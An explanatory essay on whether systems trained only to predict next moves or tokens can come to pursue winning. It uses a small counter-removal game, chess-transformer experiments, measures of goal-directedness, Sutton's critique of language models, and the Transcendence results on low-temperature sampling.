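# Can a system trained only to predict what happens next learn to pursue winning?

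## What the question asks, shown in a small game

Programs that play games learn in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games, and the training procedure makes the moves that led to wins more likely. In predictive training, a program learns from recorded games to predict the next move or position. Large language models also begin with predictive training, but on text. Purely predictive training corrects the program only for wrong predictions and does not reward winning.

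Researchers disagree about whether a program that learns only by prediction can come to pursue winning. Some say it has no notion of success, so it can at best match the players whose games it learned from. Others point to programs that outplay those players. The two sides often mean different things by "pursue" or disagree about whether the program was given information about winning. A game small enough to solve on paper helps with both problems.

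### One set of moves, two games

Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap until it is empty. These rules do not specify who wins. The player who takes the last counter wins under normal play and loses under misère play. Siegel (2017), in *Misère games and misère quotients*, writes that mathematicians "impose" one of these conditions on a game, which is the right word because the condition is separate from the rules for moving.

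The number of counters left is the state, taking one or two is an action, and the step from 5 counters to 3 is a transition. A transition model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number the learner receives during training that rates an outcome, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A value function gives the expected final result from a state for a player who follows a given policy.

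Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, solve a slightly larger version (take one, two or three) by working backward from the end, and the same method works here. Call a state lost if the player to move loses against best play, and won if that player can force a win. Under normal play, 0 is lost because the opponent has just taken the last counter. From 1 or 2 the player can empty the heap, so both are won. From 3 every move leaves the opponent 2 or 1, so 3 is lost. From 4 or 5 the player can leave 3, so both are won. From 6 every move leaves 5 or 4, so 6 is lost. The pattern repeats, so the lost states are the multiples of 3.

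Under misère play, whoever takes the last counter loses, so a player facing an empty heap has won. A player facing 1 counter has to take it, so 1 is a lost state. A player facing 2 or 3 can win by leaving 1. Every move from 4 leaves 2 or 3, from which the opponent can win, so 4 is also lost. The lost states are 1, 4, 7 and so on, each one more than a multiple of 3.

| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
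|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play: winning move | take 1 | take 2 | lost | take 1 | take 2 | lost | take 1 | take 2 |
| Misère play: winning move | lost | take 1 | take 2 | lost | take 1 | take 2 | lost | take 1 |

With 5 counters on the table, the right move is to take two under normal play and one under misère play. Ferguson's procedure for labelling states differs between the two versions only in the line that labels the final position. Changing that one bit of information switches the right move at 2, 5, 8 and every third number after that.

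Now train a transition model on this game. Its examples look like "5 counters, take two, 3 counters", and they are identical under both conditions. The model can reach zero error, on as much data as anyone likes, and be equally compatible with either way of winning. So transitions alone do not determine what winning is. (If the records ended with an announcement of the winner, the two versions would differ, but then somebody would have put a goal signal into the data. A goal signal is any information reaching the learner that marks some outcomes as better than others: a reward, a result label, a ranking, a filter on the data.)

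Looking at the heap doesn't help either. *Advances in Losing* reports Fraenkel's observation that in many games of this type, a player who does not know the strategy can't tell whether a position is strong or weak. A chess player can at least count pieces, though the count is only meaningful to someone who already knows what ends the game.

### What the players' choices add

Suppose the learner also gets records of games between people who wanted to win. Each of them is a demonstrator, a player whose recorded behaviour is the training data. Behavioural cloning trains a policy π to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, with no reward. Over recorded states *s* and actions *a*, it minimises

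$$-\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

which grows whenever the policy gives low probability to the move that the person made.

Suppose these people find the right move at 5 counters four times in five. An observer who does not know which version they are playing can soon work it out. Each "take two" favours normal play by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and each "take one" favours misère play by the same odds. Ten records with eight "take two" and two "take one" give odds of 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, for normal play. A list of legal transitions gives even odds however long it is, and so do records of people moving at random.

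The clone does not do this calculation. Its loss contains no term for winning, but it learns to take two counters with probability 0.8. This policy already favors the right move because the demonstrators wanted to win.

The records can't fully reveal the players' goal, because people trying to lose at misère play would make the same moves as people trying to win at normal play. Every attempt to infer a goal from behaviour faces this ambiguity. It also matters which part of the game the records cover. Nim is related to the heap game but has several heaps, and a player may take any number of counters from one heap. Ferguson gives Bouton's strategy for misère Nim, which is to play exactly as in normal play until the opponent leaves just one heap larger than one, and then to cut that heap to one or zero, whichever leaves an odd number of single counters (in normal play, an even number). A million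 perfect moves from before that point would therefore give no information about whether taking the last counter is good or bad.

### Three claims that come apart

"It learned to win" can mean that the system plays better than its demonstrators (strength), that something inside the system or in its output tracks who is winning (representation), or that the system steers towards the win (pursuit). People arguing about predictors often establish strength or representation and then assume pursuit.

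A player can play perfectly from any heap of up to 100 counters by following a printed table of the right moves, even though the table contains no estimate of who is ahead. A commentator who correctly judges who is winning in every position has such an estimate, but isn't pursuing a win because they never make a move.

Chess is a less artificial case. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a very strong chess engine that searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict those percentages. Their program plays the move with the highest predicted percentage, without searching ahead. In their tournament, the largest network rated 2299, below the 2711 of the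 Stockfish version that had labelled the data. The network clearly represented who was winning, since its output was the estimated chance of winning.

Yet it sometimes failed to finish games it had rated as won. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, not a score, and Ruoss and colleagues had mapped all of these to 100%. The network also sorted its predictions into a limited number of bins, so a mate in three and a mate in five tied for best. With no record of its earlier moves, the program could keep switching between winning plans, and the small chance of error on each extra move could add up to a draw or a loss. Even with a goal signal in every training label, a network can accurately estimate who is winning without playing steadily toward the win.

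### Testing for pursuit

We need a test for pursuit that does not depend on looking inside the system or guessing at its feelings. Nate Soares (2023) offers the basis for one in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. In his "behaviorist" sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, and he makes no claim about its internal states. One of his examples is chess, where a program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board to checkmate.

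The test for a predictor is whether it still plays to win in unfamiliar situations, such as positions the demonstrators never reached, games against opponents who move strangely, or games where the usual route is blocked. Nim is useful for the last of these because a winning position can have more than one winning move. With heaps of 13, 12 and 8, a player wins by taking 9 from the first, 7 from the second or 7 from the third. If the demonstrators always took 9 from the first heap, the tester can forbid moves on that heap for one turn. A system that pursues winning will find one of the other two winning moves, whereas one that learned only the habit will have no basis for choosing among the moves that remain.

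Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the system may be pursuing the goal but lack the skill to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means performance no better than random, so a weak player that does its best still scores 1. This method requires measuring the capabilities separately, which is easier for stacking blocks than for chess.

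*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives another way to put a number on pursuit. It treats a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming the system is optimising for that outcome predicts its behaviour well. For each possible level of success, the method takes the most random policy that reaches it. It then picks the policy that best fits the observed moves and measures how much better that policy predicts them than a uniform guess does. A player who takes two at 5 counters with probability 0.8 scores 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, in natural-log units. One who always takes two scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. At 3 counters under normal play, against a perfect opponent, both moves lose and the score is zero whatever the player does, so lost positions can't show whether a player is pursuing a win. A player who reliably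 makes the losing move when a winning one is available also gets the maximum score, so the measure needs a separate check on whether the player is aiming to win or to lose.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran something close to the practical test. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves, after removing from the data every position with a set of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, slightly less than the 58.8% it solved of ordinary ones.

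The network had mixed results in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row but keeps the same goal. Against five weakened settings of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth of six in Chess960, while its Lichess rating was about the same in both (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on memorised openings and play worse when the pieces are shuffled, whereas Stockfish searches afresh each time.

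They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last. It won 31 of 250 games as White and did somewhat better as Black (the text gives 76 wins, though the table of results implies about 45), even though Black's objective was new to it. This is weak evidence of pursuit, because the network receives only the board position and cannot detect that the objective has changed. Capturing is usually good in ordinary chess, and it also helps Black in Horde. Chess960 is the fairer test, and it provides real but modest evidence of pursuit.

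Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. One of their reasons is granularity, meaning that behaviour may not show whether a player's goal is to win a tennis match or to win it by a certain margin. The same problem arises in the heap game, where under normal play the goals "win" and "take the last counter" always lead to the same moves. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but once an experimenter has named the goal and the range of disturbances, two systems can still differ in how reliably they reach it.

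### The objection that chess programs have no goals

A different objection is that even a very strong chess program fails the test once the disturbances are large enough. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, points out that such a program does not protest when its opponent makes illegal moves, bait weaker players into errors, or look for more games to win. The post argues that many possible goals look like "trying to win" when play is limited to legal chess moves, but only a few of them still do in the wider world, and training on chess does not select for those few.

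The post grants that "trying to win" explains the program's choices among legal moves very well. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replies that chess systems are safe because they have so few possible actions, and that this is no evidence against their pursuing a goal. Both sides therefore accept that explanation of how the program plays, but they disagree about what to call a goal limited to the game.

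MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome its decisions cannot affect. A program that can output only legal moves cannot arrange another game, so its failure to arrange one is no evidence about how it plays this one. Steering on the board is also no evidence of steering anywhere else. The claim that a system "pursues the win" is therefore incomplete until someone states which situations and actions it covers. This is harder to do for language models, because they can output any text. The poster expects that a language model trained to play chess would get good at it without acquiring any desire to win, but offers no experiment.

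### Where a goal signal can get in

When a predictor seems to play to win, we next need to find out where its information about winning came from. There are six possible sources.

1. The loss can contain it, as a reward or as a target like the win percentages of Ruoss and colleagues. Policy improvement, which means changing a policy towards actions with higher value, needs a goal signal of some kind, because without one there is nothing to define value.

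2. The data can contain it, because the demonstrators were trying to win. Mészáros and colleagues used behavioural cloning and no reward, but their demonstrator was Stockfish, a program built to win.

3. The choice of data can contain it. Let two players move at random under normal play and keep only the moves of whoever went on to win. At 5 counters, two-thirds of the surviving moves take two. The players had no aim and the cloning loss is unchanged; the person who filtered the games supplied the goal.

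4. The context can contain it. If each record carries its result, a user can give the predictor "the player to move won" and take its predictions given that fact, which is called conditioning. On the same random games this also yields "take two" with probability two-thirds, this time with nothing thrown away.

5. The sampling rule can bring it out or add it. Sampling temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before an output is drawn. At a low enough temperature, the clone that takes two with probability 0.8 takes two every time. The temperature holds no information about winning, and would amplify a mistake common to most of the demonstrators just as faithfully. Ruoss and colleagues added a goal signal outright when they repaired their wandering program: if its top five moves all rate above 99% and Stockfish confirms it, Stockfish picks among them.

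6. A planner can contain it. A planner tries out sequences of actions in a transition model before choosing one, and it needs some way to rank where they end. In the heap game that is the label on the empty heap. Flip the label, leave the transition model alone, and at 5 counters the planner takes one instead of two.

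## Sutton's argument that a learner without a goal has no better or worse move

In the heap game, a planner can't choose a move until someone labels the empty heap as a win or a loss. Richard Sutton thinks language models likewise lack a goal, and that this makes them the wrong foundation for an intelligent system. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, won the 2024 Turing Award for that work, and wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an influential essay on why general learning methods overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. He made his argument piecemeal in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. The argument has four steps.

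1. A language model learns from examples of what a person did in some situation. It does not learn by trying things and seeing what follows.
2. An action is right only relative to a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward. A language model has no goal, so for it there is no right thing to say.
3. Nothing that happens while people use the model can therefore show it that it said the wrong thing, so it cannot improve in use.
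4. Prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth, which the learner can check later. Where there is no right answer there is nothing to guess at, so what the model took from text cannot serve as prior knowledge for later learning.

The claim that an imitator can't outplay its teachers is separate from these steps. Silver and Sutton (2025) make a hedged version of it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. (David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, worked on the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero.) The steps and the conclusion should be tested separately, because some of them hold up much better than others.

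### How a goal makes one move better than another

The claim that right and wrong moves need a goal is the strongest part of the argument. Sutton's own invention, temporal-difference learning, shows why. A chess player wants to win, but the win may come forty moves later. The program therefore learns from changes in its value function. When the player captures a piece, the predicted result rises, and the rise immediately reinforces the capture. After a step from state *s* to state *s′*, the program computes

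$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

where *r* is any reward on that step and *V* is the predicted result. A positive δ makes the move more likely in future, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

Suppose two beginners play the heap game at random. If the player who takes the last counter gets +1 and the other gets −1, taking two from a heap of 5 eventually earns a positive δ on average. If the rewards are swapped, the same move eventually earns a negative δ on average. With no rewards, a value function that is zero everywhere is exactly right, so every δ is zero and the program has no basis for preferring one move to another, however well it knows the rules.

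Sutton borrows the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he says that a system without goals is merely behaving. A comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that the goals need not be the system's own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. If someone enters a chess clone in a tournament, some of its moves are better than others for that person, and the clone may play very good ones. The absence of a goal in the clone's training loss is therefore a reason to doubt that it pursues winning, but not evidence about how well it plays.

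### Predicting a person and predicting the world

Patel first objected that nobody could predict trillions of tokens (fragments of text) without a model of the world. Sutton answered that a language model only mimics people, who do have such a model. He said a true model of the world predicts what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction isn't exactly a guess about what comes next, followed by a correction. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action and not the world's response to that action.

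That is a fair description of a chatbot taking its turn, but it fits the training less well. The transcript of a conversation contains both sides, and the record of a chess game contains both players' moves. A network that learns from the whole record predicts White's moves and Black's replies with the same loss, and for White, Black's reply is part of how the environment responds. In the heap game line "5 counters, take two, 3 counters", a player chooses the middle entry and the rules determine the last. A text predictor that learns such lines is therefore learning a policy when it predicts the move and a transition model when it predicts the new count.

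Patel also pointed out that a language model will answer if asked what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said it would not be surprised if the user said something different, meaning that the unexpected reply would not change the model. This objection is about learning during use, and it would apply equally to a perfect physics simulator that nobody updates.

Sutton instead wants an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the current state, and a transition model. He says the agent learns the transition model from what happened after it acted, not from reward, although the model also has to predict reward as a "small, crucial part" of the whole. A transition model has ground truth in his sense because the next position confirms or corrects its prediction, such as that taking two from 5 leaves 3.

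The transition model of the heap game has no goal either, so it has no better or worse move, but its predictions can still be wrong. By Sutton's own account, then, a learner can have knowledge without a goal, so "there is no goal" doesn't imply "there is no truth". If language models lack ground truth, it must be because of what they predict. That objection doesn't apply to a pure transition model, but the objection about having no preferred move applies fully.

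### Whether prediction counts as a goal

When Sutton asked what goal a language model could have, Patel suggested next-token prediction. Sutton's answer was: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." The mathematics of training bears him out. A predictor with parameters θ minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

over a text *x* that stays the same whatever the predictor outputs. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

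$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[R(\tau)]$$

where the policy π itself produces the games τ, so a change in the policy changes which positions come up. A chess clone that gives high probability to a blunder during training still gets the grandmaster's next position. It pays for the poor prediction and never has to defend the ruined game. Training on fixed records therefore gives it no practice in steering. (The same can't be taken for granted once a predictor's output reaches the thing it predicts, which is the subject of a later section.)

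About a week after the interview, Patel (2025) argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and reinforcement learning are not so different. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the reward depends on how well the model predicted the true token.

Patel's description is formally acceptable, but it adds no information about winning, as the heap game shows. Suppose the demonstrators take two at 5 counters 80% of the time, and the learner gets a reward of 1 whenever its move matches theirs. Copying their frequencies earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, and always taking two earns 0.8, so this learner ends up always taking two. Under the logarithmic loss of behavioural cloning, it would instead learn to take two 80% of the time. Both methods train the learner to agree with people, and the episode ends before the move has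 any consequence. If the demonstrators had been trying to lose, the same reward would have taught the learner to lose.

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a training task doesn't describe what the trained system thinks about. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. The neuroscientific theory of predictive coding holds that the brain itself learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong, but few people conclude from this that humans merely predict sensations.

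His example from AI is how the language model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a pure next-token task. This simple objective produced a peculiar mechanism. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that the network represents quantities such as the number of characters in the line so far along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

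Alexander's argument shows that a network doesn't necessarily lack a goal just because its loss contains none, but it doesn't show that the network has one. The comparison with evolution also favors predictors more than it seems to. Evolution selected by outcome, keeping the genes of organisms that succeeded, which is a goal signal if anything is, whereas training on text keeps whatever matched the text. The comparison with the brain has a similar problem, since animals also have pain and pleasure, which Sutton counts as their reward. The line-break result is good evidence of representation, but little evidence about whether the model pursues a goal.

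### Learning while in use

In response to the claim that nothing can correct a language model in use, Patel described one solving a mathematics problem. It tries an approach, writes that the approach is wrong, and starts again with another. Sutton did not accept this as learning.

Sutton explained why more fully in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed is another former student of his and co-founded Oak Lab with him, a company that aims to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton says that a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change while people are talking to it. Javed adds that new context does change the model's state, but the network had already learned how to respond to such context and is not learning anything itself.

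They think this is fatal because of what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep refitting to the part of the world it is in. For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic training data "a big mistake". A small program generates a small world, and people have to decide which of its output is worth learning from. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars that had trained mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator against the real world. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and make the corrections itself.

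All of this may be true, but very little of it concerns goals. A chess program that learned from millions of wins and losses stops learning when its makers freeze it, but it still has better and worse moves. Some predictors do keep learning after release. The interviewer mentioned the autocomplete model in Cursor, a programming tool, and Javed accepted it as an example of continual learning, though an inefficient one, because it pools data from many users before each update.

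Doing this one example at a time is difficult because each update damages what the network knew before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". His cure gives every weight its own step size, tiny for most of them, and keeps adding new units with random weights to maintain variety in the network. Javed says that this can't simply be applied to an existing model, so a new one would have to be trained from scratch.

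If a language model could learn during use, it could treat each user's reply as ground truth and get better at predicting that user. It would still need a goal signal to learn which of its own remarks was better. The lack of a goal and the lack of learning during use are therefore separate defects, and an engineer could fix either one without fixing the other.

### Imitation as a starting point

Patel put the standard defence of language models to Sutton, that imitation gives a model a prior about how to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, which rewards can then reinforce. Sutton rejected this, saying that a prior has to be about something. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where someone can give the system the goal of finding a proof, but said that the empirical world is different because its consequences have to be learned.

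In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel says he thinks the knowledge a system gains by imitation obviously helps it learn from ground truth later, whether or not that knowledge counts as a world model. Companies had by then used reward training to produce models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote working applications, and he doubts that anyone could have done this starting from an untrained model. He says that objecting to imitation because the goal is to learn from experience is like telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because it will be served cold.

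If a proof has 20 steps and only one of ten options works at each step, a learner that picks at random succeeds in one attempt in 10²⁰ and will almost certainly never receive a reward. If imitation has taught it to pick the right step half the time, it succeeds in about one attempt in a million, which is enough to begin learning from.

Sutton's own account of prior knowledge allows for this. He says people can supply prior knowledge in reinforcement learning because the learner can check it against reward. The clone that takes two counters 80% of the time can check that habit as soon as someone starts rewarding wins. The habit is a good first guess if the game is normal play and a bad one if it is misère play, and the clone can learn which from a run of rewarded games. It didn't need that reward while it was copying people.

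AlphaProof, the leading example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also works this way. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. That ratio of a thousand to one supports Silver and Sutton's view that most of the improvement comes from experience, though the fact that AlphaProof started from human proofs supports Patel.

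By 2026 Sutton had changed his position, or at least his emphasis. He told Sequoia Capital that "there's nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that he had said as much at the start of *The Bitter Lesson*. He now described language models as an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed accepted any amount of training before release, provided the system kept learning afterward.

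The remaining part of Sutton's objection is historical. In his experience, researchers who begin with human knowledge become attached to it, and those who let the machine learn for itself overtake them. He admitted to Patel that his explanation for this was speculation. The objection is still a serious warning about how to run a research programme, but it is no longer an argument that imitation has nothing to offer. Patel grants that language models learn inefficiently and depend on human data that will run out, and he expects their successors to follow Sutton's design.

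### The ceiling on the task and the ceiling on the play

Silver and Sutton also argue that an imitator can't surpass its teachers, because new theorems and discoveries lie outside existing human data by definition. An agent that had learned from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it would have needed experiments to get beyond that. Without experiments, they write, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already know.

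"Welcome to the Era of Experience" extends this criticism to much of reward training. If an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. The paper contrasts this with feedback based on results, such as a rating from someone who has eaten the cake an agent proposed. On this view, an agent can get past human level only if its goal signal comes from the consequences of its actions.

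Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had argued in 2023 against the idea of a human ceiling. He said that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. A writer can pick 53 and 59, multiply them, and write 3,127, 53, 59. The predictor gets the product first and has to factor it. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, writing the line still takes one multiplication, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky did not expect the models of the day to manage this, but he argued that the task itself does not limit a predictor to human ability. He also said that predicting a mistake can be harder than making it, because the predictor has to model the writer well enough to foresee which mistake it will be.

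*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write notes on patients with a new disease that they don't understand. One note records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later spiked a fever. To predict the fever reliably from the earlier part of the note, a predictor would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctor doesn't have.

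The example also weakens Sutton's first premise. Someone wrote "spikes a fever" because the patient spiked one. When people record events, the next word depends on what happened, so a predictor that learns from the record learns partly about the world.

Critics of Yudkowsky accepted that the task has no upper limit but denied that we can infer much from this about what training will produce. One of them imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. However hard that is in principle, a network that trains on the game and wins a third of the time is unremarkable, because random play does equally well.

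Another critic argued that a far more advanced language model, trained on every human chess game except those involving engines or cheating, would use its capacity to model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion. The model would play brilliant human chess but lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish.

Both sides are right, because one is talking about a limit on prediction and the other about a limit on play. In the earlier example of 5 counters under normal play, suppose that half the demonstrators take two, the right move, 95% of the time and the other half do so 65% of the time, which makes 80% overall. A predictor that can't tell the groups apart does best by giving "take two" a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.50. One that recognises the player's group from earlier moves brings the loss down to 0.42 but plays no better overall. It finds the right move 95%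 of the time when it continues a strong player's game and 65% when it continues a weak player's, which still averages 80% across all the games.

Better prediction can work against strong play. If only one person in a thousand finds the winning move in a position, an accurate predictor assigns that move a probability of 0.001, and assigning it a higher probability would raise the loss. The next section gives the proof that a policy that averages its teachers can't beat the best of them.

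The two ceilings are the same only when the output is a forecast. A system that predicts fevers better than any doctor is better than doctors at that job. Chess records usually end with the result, which is also something to forecast. Predicting it well from the moves requires judging who is winning, and the predictor can become better at this than the players. But this is skill at judging a game rather than playing it, and nothing in the training leads the predictor to use it when predicting a human move.

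## Chess models trained only on weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the moves of chess players rated 1000 or less on Lichess, with no reward for winning. Players rated 1000 often blunder several times in one game, but the network played at about 1500, which is roughly the average Lichess rating. The paper also proves a version of the claim that an imitator can at best match its teachers. Both results are correct because they apply to different ways of choosing moves from the trained network's predictions.

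### Why an average can't beat the best player in it

Suppose that *k* players supply the training data. (Zhang and colleagues call them experts, however weak they are.) In position *x*, player *i* makes move *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*), and each recorded move comes from one of the *k* players at random. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) rates every move, but only so that an observer can score the players and the model. The model never receives it. Let *R*(*f*) be the average reward of a player or model *f* over a fixed set of test positions. Transcendence is the case in which the trained model *f̂* satisfies

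$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

which means that it scores higher than its best demonstrator and not merely higher than a typical one.

Behavioural cloning pushes a network to match the frequencies in its data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is the average of the players:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The expected reward in a position is each move's reward times its probability, summed over the moves. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the expected rewards too:

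$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

By Proposition 1 of the paper, the clone can't outperform the best player it imitates, because its performance is an average of the players' performances and an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

The proof covers single decisions, but a game is a series of them. Take the heap game under normal play with 8 counters. To be sure of winning, a player must take two at 8 and, if the opponent then takes one, two again at 5. Ann always gets 8 right but chooses at random at 5, and Tom does the reverse. Against an opponent who punishes every mistake, each wins half the time. A clone that sees only the current heap gets each decision right three times in four, so it wins 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of its games, more than either Ann or Tom.

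A clone that is given the whole game so far does not have this advantage. A game that began with the right move at 8 is twice as likely to be Ann's as Tom's, so the clone plays the right move at 5 only two times in three. It wins 0.75 × 2/3 = 50% of its games, the same as the average of its teachers. The chess networks of Zhang and colleagues also take the whole game so far as input, so Proposition 1 is a reasonable guide to their complete games as well.

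### How a lower temperature gets around the proof

Proposition 1 assumes that the program draws its moves with the probabilities it learned. Nobody has to run it that way. Suppose that a position has six legal moves and that, across all the players, the best one has probability 0.5 and the other five have 0.1 each. Sampling as trained finds the best move half the time. Now square each probability and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

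$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 5 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.30} \approx 0.83$$

The program now plays the best move 83% of the time, and it would do so every time if it always chose its most probable move. Squaring the probabilities is the same as sampling at a temperature τ of 0.5, since the usual definition of temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ. Always choosing the most probable move is the limit as τ goes to zero.

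This works because the mistakes in the example are scattered. If 60% of the players make the same blunder and the other 40% find the best move, the procedure makes play worse.

| How the program draws its move | Best move found, mistakes scattered | Best move found, 60% share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities as trained | 50% | 40% |
| Probabilities squared | 83% | 31% |
| Top move every time | 100% | 0% |

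Zhang and colleagues describe taking the model's top move as a majority vote among the players, though the best move needs only more votes than any other move. They prove that low temperatures lead to transcendence exactly when the top-move version of the model beats the best player, and that this happens in two simple cases.

In one case, a single player plays perfectly except when moving at random, and the "crowd" is that player's many attempts at similar decisions. In the other, several specialists each play perfectly in some positions and randomly elsewhere. Ann and Tom are close to the second case. Their clone gives the right move a probability above one half at both 8 and 5 counters, so at a low temperature it wins every game from 8, which neither Ann nor Tom can do.

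### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50-million-parameter networks called ChessFormers. They drew the training data from the roughly one billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three networks on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. These rating caps worked against strong play because they excluded the better players.

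A ChessFormer takes a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. It gets no separate description of the board or the rules, so it can output an illegal move. If it produced no legal move in five attempts, Zhang and colleagues counted the game as lost. Each network played 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish. The researchers measured these levels' ratings as 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against human-imitating bots on Lichess.

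At a temperature of 0.001, which effectively means always choosing the top move, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. (Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure nearer 1450 for the 1000 network.) They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as expected from Proposition 1. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

A person's rating partly reflects the clock, so the comparison may make the networks look stronger than they are. According to *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a newer chess transformer, 24.5% of Lichess blitz games end because a player runs out of time. A network in a test match can't lose that way. However, the clock can't be the whole explanation, because the same network played worse at higher temperatures, also without a clock.

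Zhang and colleagues also examined the source of the gain. They took 100 games that the 1000 network had played at low temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of the network's moves, they drew 100 alternatives from its unsharpened probabilities in the same position, then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to just under 40%. That is only about two percentage points per move, but the games averaged 38 moves, and in some positions the gain was more than five points. The network was still a fairly weak player, but it lost fewer games through bad moves, and it chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

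"Voting" only loosely describes what happens in most of these games. By about move 15 nearly every chess position is new, so the training data contain at most one recorded move for it. The network has to use similar positions to estimate what a crowd of players would have done. As evidence that it can, Zhang and colleagues offer a two-dimensional map of the network's internal activity, on which positions with similar chances of winning tend to lie close together. The map suggests that the network represents the chances of winning, but the network's chess rating is better evidence that it generalises to new positions.

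### Why the 1500 network failed

Zhang and colleagues think that the players below 1500 didn't disagree enough. They measured disagreement in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, using the normalised entropy

$$H = \frac{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 n}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the share of players who chose move *y* and *n* is the number of legal moves. It is 0 when everyone makes the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally common. In the six-move example it is 0.84 when the mistakes are scattered and 0.38 when 60% of the players share a blunder. In the Lichess data, average entropy fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. On this account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with added noise.

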